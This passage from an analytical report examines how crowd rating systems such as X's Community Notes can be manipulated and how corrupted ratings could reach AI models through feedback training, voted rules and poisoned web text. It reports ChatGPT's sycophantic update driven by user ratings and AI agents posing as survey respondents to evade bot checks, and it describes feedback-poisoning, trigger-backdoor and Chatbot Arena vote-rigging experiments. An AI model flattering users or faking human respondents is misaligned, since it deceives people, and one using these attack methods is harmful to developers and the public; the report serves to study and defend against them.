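The precedent rule compares only ratings, so the past notes can be about anything. It also removes an odd feature of X's current score, in which a supportive rating can sometimes count against a note. As long as raters' viewpoints and the list of past notes stay fixed, more support can never make a note lose its place.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule selected 75.4% of the notes that X had published and another 35,945 that X had not. Randomly chosen raters marked these additional notes "helpful" 85.8% of the time, almost the same as the 86.5% for notes that only X had published. When both methods accepted a note, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

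These results are promising for honest notes, but the rule doesn't stop slow manipulation. Used alongside X's current scorer, it makes suppression by one account much harder but promotion by five accounts much easier. It barely protects against suppression by ten established accounts, which can hide 78.7% of displayed notes, compared with 82.9% under the core scorer alone. Ten accounts can also promote 48.0% of pending notes, up from 18.3%.

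A stricter version accepts a note only if it would still qualify after losing one supporting rating on either side. This brings the share of pending notes that a single account can promote back down to 0.2%, but ten accounts can still promote 43.5%. The stricter version also adds 19,927 notes instead of 35,945, and its median lead over X shrinks to about ten minutes.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that raters' viewpoints and the list of past decisions stay fixed, but a patient attacker would try to change both. It therefore doesn't cover an account that moves to the other side by rating other notes before the next update. If X kept adding to the list of past decisions, an attacker could first promote five notes with weak evidence. Later notes with the same weak evidence might then qualify by comparison with them, unless a rejected note prevented this. The attacker would need to promote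 the five notes only once and could benefit for years. X could prevent this by accepting precedents only after an independent check, or by using a fixed list from before the rule began.

### Which costs keep rising

The table compares the defences under the conditions described above. Platforms can combine them. Maleki and colleagues show that if the attacker has to pay for each defence separately, a single defence with a recurring cost is enough to keep the attacker's total cost rising.

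| Defence | Attack it hinders most | Attacker's cost over time | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population sampling | Promotion of a chosen note by a few accounts | Keeps rising, because the attacker must maintain a share of the whole pool | Requests for ratings, and some good notes blocked by chance |
| Influence limiter | Repeated harm by a limited number of accounts | Rises with each harmful rating, but not while the accounts wait | Newcomers have little influence |
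| Fading scores | Use of accounts after a long idle period | Keeps rising, but slowly | Volunteers lose standing during a break |
| Penalties for sudden change | Heavy use of a good record over a short time | Recurs after each burst of bad ratings, but hardly applies to a single vote | People who change subjects or habits may lose trust |
| Hidden test items | Careless or consistently biased rating | Recurs with each new test, though AI makes it cheap | Time spent on tests, and unfair treatment of dissent on value questions |
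| Phone checks and account age | Large numbers of quick, cheap accounts | Age is paid once; phone costs recur only if the platform checks again | Waiting, and exclusion of people without an accepted number |
| Proof of personhood | One person posing as many | Mostly paid once per credential; recruited people may want paying again | Loss of privacy and extra effort |
| Minimum support from both sides | Promotion by a one-sided crowd | Mostly paid once, when the attacker builds opposed rating histories | Good notes wait for approval from the smaller side |
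| Precedent rule | Suppression by one or two accounts | Mostly paid once, and weak precedents could make later attacks cheaper | Readers may see more manipulated notes |

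## How corrupted ratings could reach an AI's norms

A crowd that attackers have manipulated can affect an AI system in three ways. A developer can train a model on the crowd's ratings, or use them to write the model's rules. A model can also read text that a crowd has written and approved, such as a Wikipedia article.

Nobody has publicly traced a false rating to a changed norm in a widely used AI assistant. Researchers have evidence for some of the steps between the two, and the rest are inference.

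| Route | Links with direct evidence | Links that are inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | X trains a note-writing model on past ratings, and planted feedback has changed small models in experiments | Farmed accounts could shift a model that people use |
| Written rules | Two AI developers have consulted the public about their models' rules | An always-on vote could supply such rules, and an attacker could capture it |
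| Crowd-edited text | Links to propaganda sites appear in Wikipedia, and chatbots repeat some of the sites' claims | Planted text could change a model's values as well as its answers to particular questions |

### Training a model on what the crowd approves

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer uses those predictions as a reward while training the first model. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed a version called reinforcement learning from community feedback, which replaces the usual small group of labellers with Community Notes contributors. Three of the nine authors work on Community Notes at X. Their proposal has four steps:

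1. A reward model learns from past ratings how contributors of different types would rate a note.
2. When the writing model drafts a new note, the reward model predicts those ratings.
3. The predicted ratings give the draft an expected note intercept.
4. Training makes the writing model more likely to produce notes with a high expected intercept.

False ratings would enter at the first step. Ten farmed accounts are too few to change X's data as a whole, but the reward model has to learn what each side thinks about each subject, and it may have few ratings to learn from.

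Suppose contributors have written 200 notes about a small country's politics, each with 57 honest ratings, and a fifth of those 11,400 ratings come from one political side. If one person controls ten accounts that pose as members of that side and rates every note from each account, this adds 2,000 ratings to the side's 2,280. By working about 17 hours, that person would supply 47% of the evidence about what the side approves of on this subject. No one has tested such an attack, and a developer might notice ten accounts that rate everything.

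Li and colleagues worried more about what a model might learn from honest ratings. If raters sometimes prefer a persuasive note to an accurate one, training on their approval rewards persuasion. A model might also settle on bland notes that offend nobody.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations rather than notes as the community feedback, and trained a model to predict which of two papers would get the stronger reception. Citations also accumulate continuously, and researchers can agree to cite each other, so a patient group could try to farm them too.

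### X's note writers already learn from ratings

X has let AI accounts propose notes since September 2025. In an early count, CJR found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. From September 2025 to March 2026, AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those that X displayed, according to R Street Institute's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform*. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

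Raters seem to like these AI notes. In the full study, R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes reached "helpful" status. Among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged "helpful". Raters praised the AI notes for being direct, well sourced and neutral in tone, and complained most often that they were unnecessary.

Most of this output now comes from X itself. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reported that six accounts run by the company wrote 55% of all "helpful" notes in September 2026. Counting the notes that X's software later deleted, about 9% of these accounts' notes succeeded, so their large share comes more from volume than from an unusual success rate. A change in this one system now affects more than half of the corrections readers see.

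*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software, which X calls the Community Writer, uses ratings at several stages. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok, the company's chatbot, further trained on what people previously found helpful. Another customised model predicts whether a draft will succeed and rejects weak ones. A separate check compares each draft with the software's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. After publication, a "Deletion Model" checks incoming ratings every minute and removes notes that seem likely to fail.

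This is direct evidence that an always-on crowd rating system shapes the output of a working AI model. But Miller and colleagues describe the extra training only for the note writer, not for the general version of Grok. X also forbids other developers from using its content to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

### Teaching the note writer to stay silent

The Deletion Model may make it easier for attackers to suppress an AI note. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if it is very confident the note will fail, or after five if it is less confident. To suppress a human-written note, attackers must keep it below the threshold while other people go on voting, but an AI note could be deleted before most of those people have seen it.

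The model uses the number of ratings of each type that a note has received from the left, centre and right of the viewpoint scale. A few accounts with opposed rating histories could therefore imitate rejection from all sides. X has published the training code, so an attacker could build a similar model and work out which early votes are likely to trigger a deletion. It is unknown whether this would work on the live system. The Community Writer can try again one hour and three hours after publishing an unsuccessful note, so the attacker might have to vote down several versions.

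Deleted notes then join the list of recent failures, which could lead the software to reject similar drafts. That effect would fade quickly because the list holds only 100 notes. The Community Writer published notes on about 1,400 posts a day in June 2026, so even if only a fifth failed, the whole list would be replaced in less than nine hours. Training could make the effect last much longer.

Suppose 18 of 200 past notes on a subject succeeded, about the usual rate, and an attacker had suppressed another 18 that would have succeeded. A model trained on these results would conclude that such notes succeed half as often as they would without the attack. The Community Writer also has a model that predicts which posts are worth a note, so it could learn to skip the subject altogether. X's quota rules also favor skipping it, because an AI account with a net success rate of 20% may publish 500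 notes a day, while one with 10% may publish only 50. By suppressing 18 notes by hand, an attacker could therefore stop the software from proposing many more.

Sincere disagreement, such as the deadlock over the Los Angeles vote count, could teach the same lesson. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes the same obstacle for her own AI note writer. A model rewarded for predicted approval has an incentive to avoid intensely partisan subjects, even though readers may need corrections most on those subjects.

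X now also lets contributors influence drafts. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors refine it through ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues studied 19,146 such notes with 211,850 pieces of human feedback, or about 11 per note. If an attacker's four accounts each added one piece of feedback to a typical note, they would supply more than a quarter of its total. This would change only that note, unless X also used the feedback for training.

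### Experiments with planted feedback

The closest experimental evidence comes from *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down, like any chatbot user.

In one test, the attacker tried to make a model describe an invented animal, called a wag, as real. The attacker told the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, either describe the animal or say that no such species exists. The attacker upvoted every false description. The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 200 of these planted examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

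They then asked multiple-choice questions without mentioning a coin. The model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. The rate rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question they wanted to influence. In a similar test with false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed the attack.

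Open-ended answers were much harder to change. When asked what a wag is, the model kept giving its original answer in tests with up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them planted. With 10,000 examples, half of them planted, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 planted examples, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained the security flaw that the attacker had upvoted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does sometimes than to teach it something new. Many norms would be easier to change for this reason. A model already refuses some requests and grants others, and it sometimes challenges users and sometimes agrees with them, so an attacker would only have to change how often it does each.

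Even with only 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial claim 73% of the time. Kloft and Laskov's limit on slow poisoning relied on honest data pulling the detector back towards normal, but honest feedback about recipes or holidays does little to correct a false claim about the stock market. The attacker's share of feedback on the target subject may therefore matter more than their share of all feedback.

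All these results came from small models, and the main ones came from a single training method. With a second method, the planted claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The experiment also didn't include a reputation filter or bridging algorithm. Farmed accounts might get past such defenses, but nobody has tested the two attacks together.

Votes can influence models less directly through public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2025, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, and so could consistently vote for or against a chosen model. In an offline simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings. Ten accounts each casting three votes a day would cast that many in about five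 weeks. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences, including required logins, that make the attack more expensive.

A false ranking can affect an AI's norms only if a developer acts on it, either by releasing the version that voters seemed to prefer or by training the next one to resemble it.

### When sincere feedback changed ChatGPT

User feedback has already contributed to an unwanted change in a major AI system without any attack. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

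OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

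The episode shows that feedback can affect how a model treats people as well as what facts it states. It doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The change in the model's behavior was also large enough for users to notice within days, whereas a slow attacker would aim for a smaller one, perhaps limited to a single subject.

### Turning public votes into written rules

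Developers can also ask the public what a model's rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. They submitted 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes.

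The researchers turned statements with broad support across the groups into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and trained a model to follow it by having an AI judge answers against the principles. About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. In 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle from this public vote, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

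In 2025, OpenAI instead asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to questions that involve values. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others.

Both projects were periodic, and company staff decided how to use the results. The organisers recruited the participants, so nobody could gain influence by farming an account for a year. An attacker would have had to corrupt the recruitment or enrol false participants before it closed.

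No AI developer is publicly known to let an always-on rating system set the norms of a general-purpose model. X's Community Writer comes closest, but it learns only how to write notes that people will approve.

An open, permanent version of the Anthropic vote would be easier to attack. The 2023 project averaged about 34 votes per submitted statement. Ten controlled accounts voting alongside 34 others would cast about 23% of the votes on a proposal. If those accounts had built up opposing voting histories, Polis might also place them in different groups, making their agreement look like broad support. A developer who automatically added winning proposals to the AI's rules would turn that false agreement into a norm at the next round of training. Staff review would stop obviously harmful proposals, but a reasonable-sounding rule that favoured one side could pass.

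### Text that crowds edit and models read

The third route is through web pages and doesn't require a ratings dataset. AI models learn from these pages during training, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. A false claim that gets past a crowd of editors may therefore reach a model too.

The best-studied attempt to influence AI in this way is the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that copy material in bulk from state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. The European Union has sanctioned TigerWeb, the company in occupied Crimea that French investigators linked to the network.

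Other Russian operators have planned something closer to crowd-edited text. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites meant to influence both people and chatbots, but they are not evidence that the plans succeeded.

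Pravda links have reached crowd-edited sites. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched for them in early 2025. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four-fifths were in Russian or Ukrainian, and only 133 were in English.

The count does not show who added the links or why. Most pointed to a Crimean news site, the network's first, so many could have come from ordinary editors looking for local news. DFRLab treats overlapping biographical content in several languages as a sign of coordination, but editors also translate articles. These figures do not show that anyone farmed trusted Wikipedia accounts to place the links.

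The researchers also found 153 Community Notes that cited the network. Most did so to debunk a false claim or point out its Russian source, so counting links alone would overstate the contamination. In a simple test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, none warned users about the network.

Other websites have been less careful than the note writers. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 sites that had linked to Pravda articles within a year (*Link by link*, 2025). It reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81% of those pages treated the linked article as credible.

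How often this material reaches chatbot users depends on the questions asked. ISD reports that popular models rarely cite Pravda links. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes a study in which 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. By contrast, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.

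GDI, which assesses disinformation risks online, built its questions around claims that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered, so the 70% figure applies to chatbots at their most vulnerable, not in ordinary use. The chatbots also didn't always endorse the claims they repeated. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%.

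A developer can tell a chatbot to ignore known propaganda sites when it searches. GDI tried this with Claude and a list of 191 sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, although the test was too small to rule out a benefit. A claim from a blocked site can still reach the chatbot through an unlisted site or a Wikipedia article that repeats it.

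### What reaches the training data

Text that a model has trained on is harder to remove than a search result. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release.

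A model does not necessarily learn the text in the archive. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, by giving it the openings of articles and checking whether it could continue them word for word. It reproduced almost all of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The archive had captured that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 archived pages. Developers filter their data, so the model may never have trained on those pages.

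The test couldn't measure the effect of the Pravda network, because the model's training data ended in 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Reproducing an article also doesn't prove that a model will endorse its claims, because a model can memorise propaganda and still reject it when someone asks whether it is true.

DFRLab also cites a 2025 experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents compromised models of very different sizes. In its main tests, the attack made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing a model's answers about a war, or about which behaviour is fair, may take far more text, because its training data contains many other documents on the same subject.

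Crowd-edited text could still teach a model norms as well as facts. If Wikipedia articles consistently described one side's violence as "resistance" and the other's as "terrorism", a model might learn to judge similar acts differently. An editor with years of good standing would have a better chance of making such wording last. The effect on models is an inference, since none of these studies measured a change in a model's values.

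### One norm in many conversations

A changed norm can affect every conversation it applies to. Suppose an assistant handles 100 million conversations a day, and a corrupted rule makes it slightly less willing to criticise public officials. Even if the rule applies to only one conversation in a thousand, it affects 100,000 a day.

The change would also be harder to see. Anyone can look up a disputed note on X and examine its ratings, whereas an assistant's answers are mostly private and vary from one user to the next. Because no single answer would prove that the rule had changed, researchers would have to ask the assistant many similar questions and compare its answers with those of an earlier version.

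People who use the assistant may later rate its answers, so its influence on them could affect the next round of training. Part of this loop already exists on X, where contributors increasingly rate notes written by a model and their ratings help train it. In June 2026 the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes, and 42% of the posts with a "helpful" note had no note proposed by a human.

There is also evidence that AI text can change people's opinions. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant influenced what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. The experiment didn't follow participants for months or use their opinions to train another model, so the complete loop is still an inference.

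The loop could matter to a patient attacker because small shifts in opinion add up. Suppose a developer retrains a model every month, and false ratings always push it 2 percentage points away from the honest raters' average opinion. If those raters never changed their minds, the model would stay 2 points off however long the attack lasted. But if using the model moved their average opinion a tenth of the way towards it each month, or 0.2 points, they would have moved 2.4 points after a year. The model, still 2 points ahead of them, would then be 4.4 points from where they started.

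Other influences would probably pull people back. If people lost 5% of their accumulated shift each month, their shift would level off at 4 points and the model's at 6, three times the attacker's original push. These rates are invented, and the real effect could be close to zero. But if the loop did work like this, a developer who compared each new model only with the previous month's would see no change larger than 0.2 points after the first month.

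## Telling manipulation from real moral change, and repairing the damage

A developer who compares each new model with a fixed starting point, as well as with last month's version, can notice slow drift. Finding the cause is harder. If people's moral views are really changing, an open rating system should record slowly growing agreement between groups that used to disagree, but a patient attacker tries to produce the same record.

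Suppose approval of a rule that an AI assistant should tell parents what their teenager has confided to it rises from 30% to 60%. People may have thought harder about it, or someone may have been running farmed accounts. Investigators can't tell which by checking the rule against evidence, as they can with many factual notes.

Honest people's moral answers also change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some participants came to rely on fewer factors, perhaps because they were working out what mattered most to them, or perhaps because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues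 conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's preferences changed. A platform has even less information, because it sees only ratings from accounts it didn't recruit.

### Alarms on speed and alarms on distance

If a norm is scored from 0 to 1 by the share of people who support it, and an alarm goes off when the score moves more than 0.05 in a month, an attacker who moves the score by 0.02 a month never sets it off. After two years the score has moved 24 × 0.02 = 0.48, so a norm that a quarter of people supported now seems to have the support of almost three-quarters.

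Real opinion can move that far too. Fortune (2026) reports that 27% of US adults supported legal same-sex marriage in Gallup's 1996 polling. *U.S. support for LGBTQ+ issues remains below recent highs, Gallup finds* (2026) reports that support peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a rise of 0.44 in 26 years, or about 0.0014 a month. The table compares how three alarms would respond to the attack and to this change at its average pace.

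| Alarm goes off if the score moves | Attack at 0.02 a month | Same-sex marriage, 1996–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 in a month | Never | Never |
| More than 0.10 in a year | In the 6th month | Never |
| More than 0.20 from a fixed reference | In the 11th month | In the 12th year |

Comparing ratings against a fixed reference catches the attack, but it would also have triggered an alarm in about 2008 over the real growth in support for same-sex marriage. If the alarm blocked further movement instead of prompting a review, the system's norm would have stayed at 47% support while public support rose to 71%.

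The yearly alarm works best here because the attack is about 14 times as fast as the real change. An attacker who knew the limit could slow down to 0.10 a year, but would then need almost five years to move the score by 0.48, and the accounts would have to survive that long. Sincere opinion changes faster in some years than the averages in the table, and it can jump after a scandal or a court ruling, so even this alarm is better used to start an investigation than to block a change.

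A fixed reference also needs occasional updates, or it holds the system to the views of the year it dates from. Each update gives an attacker a new starting point, much as slow poisoning shifts what a detector classifies as normal. A developer could keep the oldest reference alongside the newest and require fresh outside evidence before each update.

Choosing a reference also means choosing between people's earlier and later views. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that common training methods can reward an AI for influencing people's preferences or for preventing those preferences from changing. A system that always follows people's latest views can win approval by changing those views, while a system tied to their old views ignores what they have learned since.

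The direction of a change is weaker evidence of manipulation than its speed. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) examined 33 moral issues using survey data from 94 societies and found that norms tend to move towards positions people can defend with arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. Drift the other way might therefore deserve a closer look, but it can happen without an attack, as when support for same-sex marriage fell back to 65% by 2026, mainly among Republicans. An attacker can also pick a norm with good arguments behind it. And a platform that treated one direction as suspicious would be biased against everyone who sincerely held those views.

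### Campaigners who organise openly

Much real moral change has come from organised campaigns. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how local antislavery groups in Britain flooded Parliament with petitions, and how a boycott of slave-grown sugar brought people together across social and religious divides. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recalls that John Newton, a deeply religious man, had felt no scruples about his part in the trade and came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. The petitioners were coordinated, and they would have looked coordinated on an always-on rating system.

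A recent campaign in Southern California is less clear-cut. In 2025 the region's air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan it was considering to phase out gas-powered appliances. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy software. The agency's board rejected the plan, and Canary Media reports that environmental and health groups later called for an investigation. According to Planning Magazine, the agency contacted about 175 of the listed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment.

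Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false, but they suggest where to draw the line between campaigning and manipulation. CiviClick's software may have helped some real opponents put their case, which is ordinary campaigning even if a machine wrote the words. Sending a comment in someone's name without their agreement is manipulation, because it fakes their support.

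Real campaign members pose a different problem. Suppose 1,000 ordinary raters have judged the rule about teenagers' confidences and 40% approve. A campaign then brings in 300 members, who all approve, and approval rises to 54%. The platform could count the new ratings in full, discount them, or ask the campaign to disclose its involvement.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work supports counting organised ratings in full. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) argues that people can improve moral principles by trying them out, and are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected can take part. After abolition, freed people's disputes over the terms of their work helped shape what others understood freedom to mean. People whom a rule harms may have little influence until they organise, so discounting organised ratings could silence those who know most about the harm.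 However, 54% is a poor measure of public opinion because it depends on which campaign took part.

Giving each member a tenth of a vote would bring approval back to about 42%. There was a case for discounting the Telegram subscribers' votes on a factual note, but it is weaker for a norm, because rating a norm also expresses what the rater wants. If a friend persuaded a teenager that her confidences should stay private, she doesn't want privacy any less because of it. Discounting also rewards secrecy, since groups that organise in public are the easiest for the platform to discount.

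Disclosure would let the platform publish both results, 54% with the campaign and 40% without it. The rule should apply to the organisation and not to individuals, because some honest members would face reprisals if their names came out. Covert attackers would not declare themselves, but the rule's main benefit is that the platform could penalise anyone who hides common control of accounts without judging anyone's opinions.

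It seems fairest to count real members in full and publish both figures, as long as the developer never changes a norm because of the open vote alone. To learn what the wider public thinks, the developer has to ask people no campaign selected.

### Surveys of people who didn't volunteer

A random-sample survey does this. Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,001 adults for its May survey on values, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. Volunteers on a rating system never match the public exactly, so the warning sign is a growing gap between the crowd's score and the survey result. In the worked example, the crowd's score would drift from stable public opinion by 2 points a month. The margin of error for a change between two surveys of Gallup's size is almost 6 points, so the drift would take about three months to detect. Detecting one month's drift would require around 8,000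 people per survey.

This works only if the respondents are real people giving their own opinions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. When Westwood told it to favour one party, its answers about candidates changed but the party membership it reported stayed much the same, which helped hide the manipulation. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average, and calculated that 10 to 52 such agents could have changed which candidate was ahead.

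Those polls were very close, and large moral shifts are harder to fake. AI agents would have to make up 64% of a survey's respondents for it to match a false rise from 25% to 73%, but only 8% to hide the first three months of drift.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's agent completed surveys but never had to last in a managed panel, a standing pool of respondents whose accounts a company tracks over time. There, an agent would also need a credible account history. One of the five authors works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise the company. The objection is a fair criticism of the experiment, but an attacker who farms reputations for a living would expect to prepare a credible history too.

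AI agents still seem to be rare in most survey panels. A Prolific-funded study of 13 companies, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them and about 16% of 400 responses from the other, Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood replied that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not let them use its detection tool. The low rates also may not last. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents, including three that run on a home computer for the price of electricity, and found that no single check reliably caught them all.

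Stricter screening can make a survey less accurate. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of removing bogus respondents from a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults. Matching people to a voter register increased the error because it also removed genuine respondents.

A better approach is to choose respondents at random instead of letting them volunteer. Westwood thinks surveys that pick telephone numbers or postal addresses this way are "likely" immune to his attack. Even then, a real person may pass the questions to a chatbot. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI for written answers. If respondents ask an assistant what to think about its own rules, their answers could repeat a corrupted norm, and the developer could mistake it for public opinion.

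The pollster might also be a fake. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 to making up survey data, which it called an "experimental project". Several major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had used Wedgewood's numbers. Another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, prompted the confession by examining the firm's raw data and asking about it. A different firm had made a similar confession in August, according to *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026). A developer who relies on outside surveys should therefore insist on seeing the individual responses and how the pollster recruited respondents.

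### Panels and published reasons

A deliberative panel brings together randomly chosen people, who hear from both sides, discuss the question and vote. An attacker can't volunteer for it, and if it meets in person, no AI agent can attend. But a panel of only 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could confirm a shift of 0.48 but not one of 0.06. Whoever picks the speakers and writes the briefing can also sway the result, and panel members may end up with views that the public doesn't share because they have spent a weekend on the subject. A panel is most useful for judging whether a change holds up after people have heard the objections to it.

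*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, sets out instructions for telling genuine moral learning from distorted values. A change counts as learning if the person has thought about the AI's view, integrated it and feels that the result represents their own values. It also counts as appropriate if the person had misunderstood a fact and changed their mind once they learned the truth. Both tests require the person's own account of why they changed their mind, which ratings don't include.

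Written reasons are weak evidence that a person wrote them. In Rilla and colleagues' tests, written answers separated AI agents from people better than timing or multiple-choice answers did, but agents using commercial models wrote more like people than agents using free models. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could join communities and fabricate consensus by imitating how people behave there. Such a group could submit a thousand different reasons for the same rule.

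Published reasons are still useful because other people can test them, no matter who wrote them. If supporters of the rule on teenagers say that disclosure to parents prevents suicides, researchers can look for evidence that it does. Part of the dispute then becomes factual, and fake accounts can't change the facts. The rest is a disagreement about how much privacy matters, and there a bad-faith argument may be as good as a sincere one.

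### Undoing a corrupted norm

To repair the damage, a developer needs records that it started keeping before anything went wrong. For each norm, the records must list the ratings that supported it, the date of each decision and the model versions trained on the result.

Suppose a rule needs 60% approval and got 620 approvals from 1,000 ratings. Investigators later suspect 80 accounts, all of which approved. Without them, approval is 540 out of 920, or 58.7%, and the rule fails. If investigators suspect only 30 of those accounts, removing them leaves approval at 60.8% and the rule stands. With a bridging algorithm, the developer would have to refit the whole model, because the suspect accounts also affected the viewpoints it assigned to everyone else. Rescoring shows how much the rule depended on the suspect accounts, but it doesn't prove they were dishonest.

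The developer can then restore the version of the rules from before the attack. If that version is a year old, restoring all of it would also discard every honest change made since. Keeping a separate record for each rule lets the developer reverse only the rules that fail. The start date is easy to get wrong because farmed accounts may have rated honestly for months. The relevant date is when their ratings first changed a decision, which may be long after the accounts joined.

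Deleting a rule does not change a model that has already trained on it. The developer has to restore a copy of the model saved before the rule was added and retrain it on the corrected data. If that copy is old, this can mean repeating months of work. Any later model that learned from the corrupted model's answers also has to be rolled back and retrained.

### What remains after the accounts are gone

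Fake ratings may have changed how honest people rated. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a website similar to Reddit. They gave some new comments a single false upvote, which made real users more likely to upvote those comments. A false downvote also attracted more downvotes, but users made up for it with extra upvotes. If rating systems for norms work similarly, deleting a false approval leaves behind the real approvals it encouraged. Hiding the running total until a person has voted would prevent some of this.

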